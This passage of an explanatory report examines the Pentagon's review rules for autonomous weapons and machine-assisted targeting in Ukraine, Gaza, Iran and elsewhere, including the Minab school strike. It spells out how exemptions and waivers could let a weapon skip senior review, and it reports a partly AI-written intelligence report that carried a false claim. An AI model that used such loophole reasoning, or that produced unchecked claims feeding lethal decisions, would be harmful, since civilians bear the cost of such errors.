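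Selva also treated the question as open. In July 2017 he told a Senate committee that it was not reasonable "to put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He also predicted a "raucous debate in the department" about whether to remove people from the decision to use lethal force, according to the International Business Times' *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general*. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it kept the standard of appropriate human judgment, and an official called the result "a clarification, not a major change". If officials later approved a lethal autonomous drone through the proper reviews, they would go back on Work's word but would not break any Pentagon rule.

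## What must the US military do before it fields a weapon that selects targets?

Before the US military fields most weapons that select their own targets, it must test them in realistic conditions, complete a legal review and obtain two rounds of approval from senior officials. Some weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in an emergency. Software that only recommends targets doesn't have to go through the procedure. These rules date from January 2023. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update them by early September 2026, but there was no public sign of a new version as of 4 December.

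The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which revised a 2012 directive, sets out the procedure. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He wanted to clear up confusion, some of it inside the Pentagon. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, reported that some leaders had seen the extra review as a barrier to autonomous weapons. The revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise on hard cases. Human Rights Watch called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons.

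### Classifying a drone that hunts radars

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that circles over an area for six hours, searches for air-defence radars and dives on any vehicle that carries one. The first step is to classify the drone. It attacks a type of target rather than a specific group that an operator has picked, so it selects its own targets and is an autonomous weapon.

Adding a mode in which an operator picks each vehicle on a screen wouldn't avoid the senior review, because a weapon with both modes needs the same approvals as one that always searches by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously. If the software could find and attack vehicles by itself but the manual requires an operator's consent for each attack, the Air Force could argue that the drone has no such mode. Commanders would then need approval before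 using it any other way, even if that took only a change of settings.

| Version of the drone | Classification | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks every target, and there is no other mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The crew can switch between picking targets and free search | Autonomous | Yes |
| It attacks any radar vehicle in the area | Autonomous | Yes |
| It jams radars and has no warhead | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
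| Under supervision, it intercepts missiles fired at a crewed ship | Operator-supervised | No |
| Under supervision, it attacks radars that threaten uncrewed aircraft | Operator-supervised | Arguably not |
| It is unarmed and sends radar positions to an officer | Not a weapon | The directive does not apply |

The sixth row depends on an exemption that the Pentagon added in 2023 for supervised weapons that attack "materiel targets" to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations. The older exemption for crewed ships and bases applies only to local defence against very fast or very numerous attacks, but the newer one has no such condition. The Air Force could send the drone ahead of a group of uncrewed bombers, have an operator watch it, and describe the destruction of every radar on the route as defence. Officials might reject that reading, but the text does not rule it out. The word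 "materiel" also protects people less than it seems to, because a radar vehicle usually has a crew.

The service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether it needs senior approval. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires any claim of exemption to be documented in writing. The working group, which includes lawyers, testers and staff from the Joint Chiefs, can advise only when a service or agency asks. The Congressional Research Service says the senior review also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which doesn't match the directive's exemption.

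### Approval before development

The hunting drone isn't exempt, so the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. That stage starts after a preliminary design review or, in a major programme, at a decision point called Milestone B, so engineers can do research and build early prototypes without these approvals. When the three officials first see the drone, the Air Force may already favour a design and have spent a good deal of money on it.

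The officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, which for this drone probably means a commander can set the search area, the duration and the kinds of radar it may attack. If wind carries the drone out of the area or time runs out, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. The design and the plan for its use must also account for risks to anything that isn't a target, such as a mobile weather radar, which is a vehicle that transmits, like the drone's targets.

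Reviewers also need plans for testing, a preliminary legal review and, if the drone uses AI, plans for following the Pentagon's ethical principles. One of these principles requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. That is difficult to ensure for a drone built to work while the enemy is jamming its radio. Engineers could add a timer that ends the search after six hours, but the drone could still chase weather radars for hours before the timer stopped it.

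### How much testing is enough

Testers first check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and suit the task. They then try the drone in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, for instance by switching radars off or setting out decoy transmitters. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and attack the drone's computers as a hacker would. If the drone uses AI, they have to show that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

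The directive requires "sufficient confidence" in the weapon and a standard of testing that reflects the harm a mistake could do, but it sets no maximum rate of mistakes. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. This is reasonable, since any weapon that is used will sometimes hit the wrong thing, but it leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable.

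A maximum error rate would at least let testers calculate how much testing they need. Suppose they want 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 100 of the drone's attacks hits the wrong vehicle. The drone would have to make about 300 attacks in independent trials without a mistake, because a drone with a 1 percent error rate has only a 5 percent chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For fewer than one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 attacks. Few test ranges could stage that many realistic attacks, so testers would have to rely on simulation. The directive encourages simulation for testing software changes, but a simulation contains only the hazards its designers thought to include.

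Testing continues after the first operational trials. The directive treats a weapon as a set of operating states with rules for moving between them. The drone might have states for searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If engineers add a fifth state, in which the drone lands on a hill and waits for a radar to switch on, they must test that state. If they change the rules for moving between states, they may have to test the whole drone again.

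### Approval before fielding

Three officials must approve the drone again before it goes into operational use. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the other two are the same. Plans were enough for the earlier approval, but this one requires evidence. Tests must have shown that trained operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the finished drone. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

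Trials, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, but sending a prototype on real operations does. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields. A finished drone from a private manufacturer would probably need only the one before fielding. Skipping the first review would save time, but the officials would have no say in the design.

Before the US military fields the weapon, lawyers must complete a full review of whether it is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. They can't determine in advance whether an attack on a radar beside a clinic will be proportionate. The people who authorise or operate the weapon remain responsible for that judgment, and their instructions may matter as much as the legal opinion. For example, an order to attack any radar within 40 kilometres could be lawful over open sea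 but reckless around a city.

### Changes and waivers

The drone needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. Adding missile launchers to its targets would almost certainly require one. Weekly retraining on new radar signals is harder to judge, because each update might be minor, yet after a year the drone could behave quite differently from the approved version. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", and officials will have to decide whether an update needs a new review more often because the Pentagon demands the latest AI models within 30 days of release.

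In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules or the separate requirement for legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. With a waiver, the Air Force would still have to test its drone and get a legal opinion, but no senior official would have to confirm that the tests were good enough. The text doesn't define urgent need or say when a waiver expires.

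Congress also requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any waiver, explain changes to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons. Just Security said it knew of no report that the country had deployed an offensive one, but noted that the Pentagon hadn't denied it. Projects under development include Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

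Some evidence suggests that weapons programmes don't follow the Pentagon's AI guidance consistently. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four officials reported their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The ten projects included surveillance and planning tools, and some were at an early stage, so these gaps weren't violations of the directive. But the office that helps manage training on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The directive requires monitoring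 of autonomous weapons even if a programme lacks the staff to do it.

Defense Secretary Hegseth has pushed for faster reviews. In a memo signed on 28 September, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he called for lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information and instructed commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Many of these weapons probably already fall under the exemption for local defence. Ten days may be plenty to review a gun with a new sight, but it is very little time to review software whose responses lawyers can understand only through test results.

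### Software that recommends targets

Suppose the Air Force takes the warhead off the drone. The drone finds radars and sends their positions to a program on the ground, which ranks them and recommends a missile for each. An officer clicks "approve" and another aircraft fires. This system doesn't need senior approval, because the officer's click counts as selecting the target and the program's output counts only as advice.

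The result could be almost the same as with the armed drone, particularly if the officer approves everything on the list. The Pentagon still has other rules for buying and testing such software, but the three officials don't have to ask what happens when it mistakes a weather radar for an air-defence radar.

This gap became more important in June 2026, when President Trump ordered changes to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. It calls for the deliberate adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor results and correct them. It doesn't specify new wording for the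 directive, and it neither repeats nor rejects the standard of appropriate human judgment.

No update has been made public three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the version that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon could have revised it without an announcement, in which case the defense committees should know. Some of the new policy may stay secret, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex. Three days after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bill would put design and safety requirements for these weapons into law, so that a defense secretary couldn't change them alone.

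### Should the rules cover the whole kill chain?

CSIS wants the update to adopt its wider definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes software. It distinguishes autonomy on board a drone, which lets the drone navigate and find targets without a radio link, from software that combines sensor reports and assigns tasks to hundreds of drones. CSIS argues that if this software can choose what to strike and order the strike, it is doing what the directive calls selecting and engaging, wherever the computer is. Rules that cover only the drones would then miss the software that makes the decision. CSIS also points out that the presidential memorandum applies controllability to AI systems themselves and places accountability at every level of command.

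CSIS is right that the text should explicitly cover software that gives the order by itself. The current text may already cover some of this software, because the military's dictionary counts equipment needed to operate a weapon as part of the "weapon system". Explicit coverage would prevent a service from testing 200 drones individually without ever testing the program that sends them all to the same place.

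But CSIS also suggests covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That goes much further than its own definition. A program that schedules fuel deliveries or forecasts the weather can lead to a kill. If three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve every such program, they would either cause delays or sign without reading. CSIS is unlikely to welcome delays, since it wants the military to experiment with autonomy sooner.

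Just Security argues for tightening the definitions in the rules without overhauling them. It says the Pentagon should specify how narrow a "specific target group" must be, so that a commander knows whether drones may pursue tanks that have scattered from their formation. It also calls for the rules to make clear how they apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. These changes would be easier to apply than an overhaul, and they address cases that soldiers are likely to meet. Just Security accepts that autonomy may eventually lie mainly in the networks that connect weapons, which is close to CSIS's view of where the technology is going.

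CSIS's definition still doesn't cover the program that only ranks radars for an officer, and a more precise target group doesn't help when the officer approves each target separately. The Pentagon could require the directive's realistic testing for such programs without requiring the three signatures. Testers would have to measure how often the program's recommendations are wrong and what it omits. This would add some delay, but much less than a full senior review.

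### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Joint Staff's revised targeting manual, approved in April 2026, describes a larger future role for machines than the Pentagon's public statements suggest. The manual is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and its report, carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the manual, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

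That passage is a forecast and doesn't authorise anything, so a weapon of this kind would still have to go through the directive's procedure. The manual's better-known phrase about AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" is ambiguous, because an action could be pointing a second camera at a truck or firing at it. If an action means firing, the phrase describes an operator-supervised weapon, which needs senior approval unless it is for an exempt kind of defence.

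The manual also warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. An appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the manual, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The Phalanx gun has been selecting and shooting at missiles for decades, though the official's statement may be true of what the Pentagon calls AI. The statement also doesn't contradict the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future.

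### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. It would be the 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). In April, Hegseth had instead told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command, which would have sat below an existing one.

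The team preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command is called Project Agincourt. Owen West, on leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, runs it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that they plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October. Their memo describes the mission as building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems with industry and "winning the cost exchange", which means the drones should cost less than whatever they destroy or force the enemy to use up. Despite the command's name, many of these drones could be remotely piloted.

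It is unclear how much of this needs a new law. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command, while National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress afterwards. According to the National Law Review article, the Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and special powers over budgets and purchases might need legislation. West and Strasiser's memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in the annual defence bill, but in early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about its support.

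The new command would have to follow the directive, as every combatant command must, and none of the published plans lets its commander approve autonomous weapons in place of the three officials. The command could still change how the procedure works in practice. The Senate committee's version would have authority over operational testing, so the organisation responsible for getting drones to troops quickly could also help decide whether those drones pass. That would make the Pentagon's independent test office more important. The reviewers may also have far more systems to review, since just one service, the Army, wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028.

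### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's procedure is internal. Anthropic tried to set a limit from outside by contractually banning the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the ban was one reason the company was designated a supply-chain risk.

According to NDTV, the company defended the ban by arguing that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for weapons that work without people, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The reliability argument could weaken as models improve, but the second would apply even to a model that never misidentified anything. The Vals AI tests described earlier give some support to the reliability argument, because general-purpose models, including one of Anthropic's, chose ambulances and a school as targets. However, those tests didn't involve software adapted and approved for a weapon.

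The government argues that if the law and the Pentagon's rules permit a weapon, officials answerable to an elected president should choose whether to use it, and a company's executives should not have a veto. Troops could also come to depend on software that its maker can restrict or withdraw. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system needed for a mission. It also orders them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is less direct, and agreeing on limits in a contract before a sale is different from being able to turn the software off during a battle.

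The Pentagon can reasonably argue that its own procedure should catch an unreliable model, since a weapon that fails realistic tests shouldn't reach the troops. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. A contract term banning fully autonomous weapons would have stayed in force in either case. It would not have addressed all of the critics' concerns, however, because a model could still have recommended targets as long as a person approved them.

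Courts have disagreed about the designation, and the later ruling, in September, favoured the Pentagon. Whatever happens to the designation, Directive 3000.09 will still allow fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. A supplier that objects will have to rely on its contract or refuse to sell.

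## What have recent wars shown about machine-assisted targeting?

In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, software has helped armies find more targets and strike them sooner. People apparently still chose or approved nearly all of the targets. Onboard guidance has probably raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit what their pilots aimed at. In Gaza and Iran, the attackers have said how many targets they struck but not how many were mistakes. The best-documented mistake, the American strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, began with an outdated record that nobody had corrected.

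### Scouts, maps and strike drones in Ukraine

A Ukrainian attack often starts with video from a small reconnaissance drone. The drone's crew marks a Russian vehicle on Delta, a digital battle map that headquarters and front-line units share. Delta also collects satellite pictures, reports from other units and video from other drones, so an officer can check whether anyone else has seen the vehicle and which weapons are in range. The officer then gives the target to an artillery crew or to the pilot of a strike drone, usually a cheap quadcopter that carries explosives and sends back live video from its nose. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead to direct the pilot and film the result.

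Software mostly helps with the search for targets. The Ukrainian defence ministry has said that its Avengers program, which looks for vehicles in drone video, spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That total may count one tank several times, and readers can't tell from it how many detections were false. Once the software detects a vehicle, people decide whether it is worth using a drone on, and a pilot flies the drone there. Ukraine has also started a project with Palantir, the Brave1 Dataroom, in which developers use Ukrainian combat data to build new AI systems.

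### When the radio link fails

Pilots often lose contact with a strike drone just before it reaches its target. Russian jammers drown out its signal near the vehicles they protect, and even without jamming the video can break up as the drone drops behind trees or a hill. An ordinary drone then crashes or flies past the target.

Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot. While the radio link still works, the pilot centres the target vehicle in the picture and locks on. The onboard computer stores that patch of the image, finds the closest match in the next frame, measures how far the match is from the drone's path and steers to close the gap. It repeats this many times a second and needs neither a radio signal nor satellite navigation. The vehicle looks larger as the drone approaches, so the computer keeps replacing the stored patch with a newer one. If smoke or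 a branch covers the vehicle when the computer replaces the patch, the new patch may show the smoke or branch instead, and the drone will steer towards that.

Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a truck 500 metres away. At 20 metres a second, the drone will take 25 seconds to arrive. If the link fails right after that lock, nobody can call off the strike when a school bus pulls up. The drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definition, because the pilot selected the truck.

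That would change if the software could choose a replacement target. If smoke breaks the lock and the program searches only for the same truck, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice, though it may confuse two similar trucks. If it accepts any truck nearby, it is selecting a target. Both programs would look the same to someone watching the drone dive, so a video of an attack is poor evidence that a drone picked its own target. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone picks its own targets, but that account remains the main public evidence.

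Armies can counter jamming without giving drones more autonomy. Both sides also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which jammers cannot affect. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, but the cable adds weight and can snag.

### How often guided drones hit

Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 study for CSIS that autonomous guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit uses about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent hit rate and about 1.3 at 75 percent, which fits the fall in drones per target that she also reported.

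The improvement is probably real, because guidance solves a problem that wasted many drones. Its size is less certain. Bondar relied largely on people who build and use the drones, and nobody randomly assigned guided and ordinary drones to comparable missions. Better units may have received the guided ones first. Ukraine also gives units points, exchangeable for equipment, for hits they can prove on video, so they upload plenty of footage of hits but have little reason to upload their misses.

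A drone that had to find its own targets would probably do worse than one whose pilot picks them out. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Suppose software finds 45 percent of targets and hits 75 percent of those, or about a third of the total. If a pilot recognises a tank under a net and locks on to it, the software doesn't have to find it. Matviyuk is only one manufacturer, but his estimate is more believable because he has a commercial reason to give a higher number.

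According to Bondar, Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which about 10,000, or roughly one in 200, had AI features. In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. These figures show that guidance is spreading, but not how many drones can select targets, because a kit that only follows a target the pilot has locked onto also counts as an AI feature.

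Investigators have traced some civilian deaths from drones in Ukraine to the pilots. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reported that Russian drone attacks around the city of Kherson had killed almost 150 civilians. The pilots could see their victims on live video, and the commission called the attacks crimes against humanity. Human control of the weapons did not protect these civilians. But when a guided drone hits the wrong car, the explosion often destroys the evidence of what went wrong, including the drone's computer. Unless the pilot's recording survives, investigators can't tell whether the pilot locked on to the wrong car or the tracking software drifted to it.

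### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used software to propose places and people as targets in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly recommends buildings and equipment to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender marks people as proposed targets. The Conversation describes reports of a third program, Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when a marked person comes home.

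Public information about the Gospel consists mostly of totals. By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, over 300 a day, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said it was using AI to select many of them and that the Gospel helped to reduce civilian casualties. It did not say how many of the buildings were wrongly targeted or how many civilians would have died without the software, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

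Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sharing a messaging group with a known fighter or changing phones often could raise the score. The army set the score at which a person became a suspect, so it could lengthen the list of suspects by lowering that score. At one point the list held as many as 37,000 people.

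According to the officers, the army approved the use of these lists early in the war without requiring anyone to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. He reviewed dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes him. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

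### What a 10 percent error rate means

The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the longest list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Intelligence staff reached the figure by checking a random sample of the software's predictions, according to Ynetnews. Checking the people it had marked is the right way to measure precision, but the staff could only compare its predictions with what Israeli intelligence already believed. If those beliefs came from the same phone records, some errors would have been counted as correct.

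The sample also didn't measure mistakes made after Lavender had marked someone. The officer quoted by Common Dreams said a target might have given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, and the army would then bomb that person at home. He thought this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. If the software is right about 90 percent of the people it marks, and 90 percent of them still carry the phone it is following, only 81 percent of strikes will be aimed at the right person.

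Even a perfect list would not have prevented most of the harm the officers described. They said the army preferred to attack suspects at home, usually at night and with their families present, because they were easiest to find there. They also said commanders routinely accepted five to 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. In many of these strikes, the software may have identified the fighter correctly, and the children next to him died because people had decided that killing him was worth their deaths.

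### The Israeli denial and later evidence

The Israeli military denies much of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It says that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately. It also denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

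Some of the disagreement may arise because the statement mostly describes what Israeli directives require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if the directives required an independent examination and officers spent 20 seconds on it.

In the statement, the military also says that it uses no AI system to identify "terrorist operatives" or predict who is one. This is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In February 2023 the head of data science at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, told a conference at Tel Aviv University that his team had used machine learning to find Hamas operatives during the 2021 fighting. The software ranked people by how closely they resembled known members. He stressed that people made the final decisions, and he may not have been describing Lavender, but his unit had plainly built the kind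 of software that the military says it does not use.

The officers' account has weaknesses too. +972 Magazine (2024), which published the investigation, identified them only by initials, and six officers may not have known how other units worked. But they were describing their own work, and several admitted things that reflect badly on them. RUSI, a London defence think tank, concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the tools seem to have helped with speed more than accuracy, although nobody can fully test this without access to the tools.

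Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. For example, rough phone locations may show that a district has emptied, but not which house a phone's owner is in. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that an audio tool had helped locate a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, from his phone calls in 2023. The strikes that followed killed him and more than 125 civilians. The software apparently helped find the right man, so the civilian deaths resulted from the decision to bomb the place where he was.

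In August 2025 journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so on these figures about 17 percent of the dead were named fighters. The Israeli military disputed the numbers, and the database would have missed fighters nobody had identified. It also covers every kind of attack, so it can't show whether the people Lavender marked were more or less likely to be fighters than those analysts found by other means. For most individual deaths in Gaza, nobody outside the military knows whether software, old data or a person's decision was responsible.

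### American strikes in Iraq and Syria, February 2024

On 2 February 2024, after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg later that month that Maven's recognition software had helped narrow down the targets. She said people checked its suggestions and decided what to attack. The military had also tried software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, and found in an exercise that it often did worse than people.

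Moore was a named official describing her own command's work, so there is little reason to doubt that the command used the software. Her account doesn't show how many targets the software found first, how many of its suggestions people rejected, or whether it made the strikes more accurate. Some of the sites were militia bases that analysts probably knew about already.

The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student who is known as the first acknowledged civilian victim of an air strike planned with AI. How he came to be killed is still unknown. The software may have marked something near him, or people may have chosen the target from older records and failed to notice he was there.

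### The war with Iran

The US military used Maven on a much larger scale in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 13,000 in 38 days, according to the White House, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

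Reports differ on what the language models inside Maven did. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not create targets directly. The Pentagon later disclosed that Maven also used Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's xAI.

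These descriptions may partly reflect different uses of the word "target". If planners give a model 3,000 sites from existing records and it ranks 1,000 of them highest, one reporter may write that it suggested 1,000 targets and another that it created none. For Minab, the second description is more accurate, because the site had been in American records for years before any language model could have proposed it.

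AI also nearly led US forces to intercept a ship by mistake. In September 2026 CNN reported that an American special operations intelligence report, written partly with AI, contained a false claim that a Chinese vessel was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. People accepted the report and planned an operation to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when others checked the claim and found the error.

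### How the Minab school became a target

The Iranian school that the U.S. destroyed stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

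An American analyst noticed the changes to the building in 2019 and noted them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to MIDB, the 1980s database that supplies the official records for American target lists. Analysts looked at the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated its entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Government auditors criticised MIDB in 2020 for long-standing deficiencies, and its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

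Before the war, analysts tried to update the records but ran out of time. They started with mobile and more threatening targets and left many fixed sites for later. That order made sense for protecting American aircraft, because missile launchers move, but it was a poor way to protect civilians, because a building's occupants can change. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old.

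Staff at Central Command entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours assembling such lists and matching them to the aims of an operation, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one and planners had not involved the team. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

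On 28 February two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to nearly 200. The later American count includes at least 123 children, and the Iranian state media count includes 168. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge of the strike, thought people had almost certainly given the missiles their coordinates. If so, the missiles worked as intended and hit a place on the target list.

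### Software, data or people?

According to the public evidence, the Minab strike resulted mainly from old data that people failed to correct or question. No report has shown that recognition software mislabelled an image of the school as a barracks, or that a program ordered the attack. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and former military officials said the same in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor adds that the military designed its AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones already in its records.

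The software still affected how people behaved. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Palantir may be right about its contractual duties, but a program that puts a ten-year-old record on the same map as this morning's video can easily lead users to think somebody has checked both.

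CNN's reporting seems to conflict with Bloomberg's. Its sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did warn users to recheck old information, and that commanders in a hurry dismissed the warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and the staff who trusted Maven were using another. The difference matters for assigning blame, because people who dismissed a warning are much more at fault than people who were never shown one.

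The rush before the war can't be the whole explanation. Analysts had about seven years after the 2019 remark to correct the entry, and several examined the building at an ordinary pace. More time in February might have led someone to look at a recent picture or search for the school's public website, but it would have helped much less if everyone had kept trusting the database. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

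Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, UN investigators also found a failure to take all feasible precautions to verify the target. They said this failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to establish what happened.

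Most of the detail about Minab comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation. But several news organisations have reported the same central facts, and satellite pictures confirm that the site had visibly changed. The Pentagon's full report would settle much of what is still uncertain, including whether planners did an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections, though the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

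### How the cases compare

Most of the systems in these wars were not autonomous weapons in the strict sense:

| System | What the machine did | Who selected the target | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
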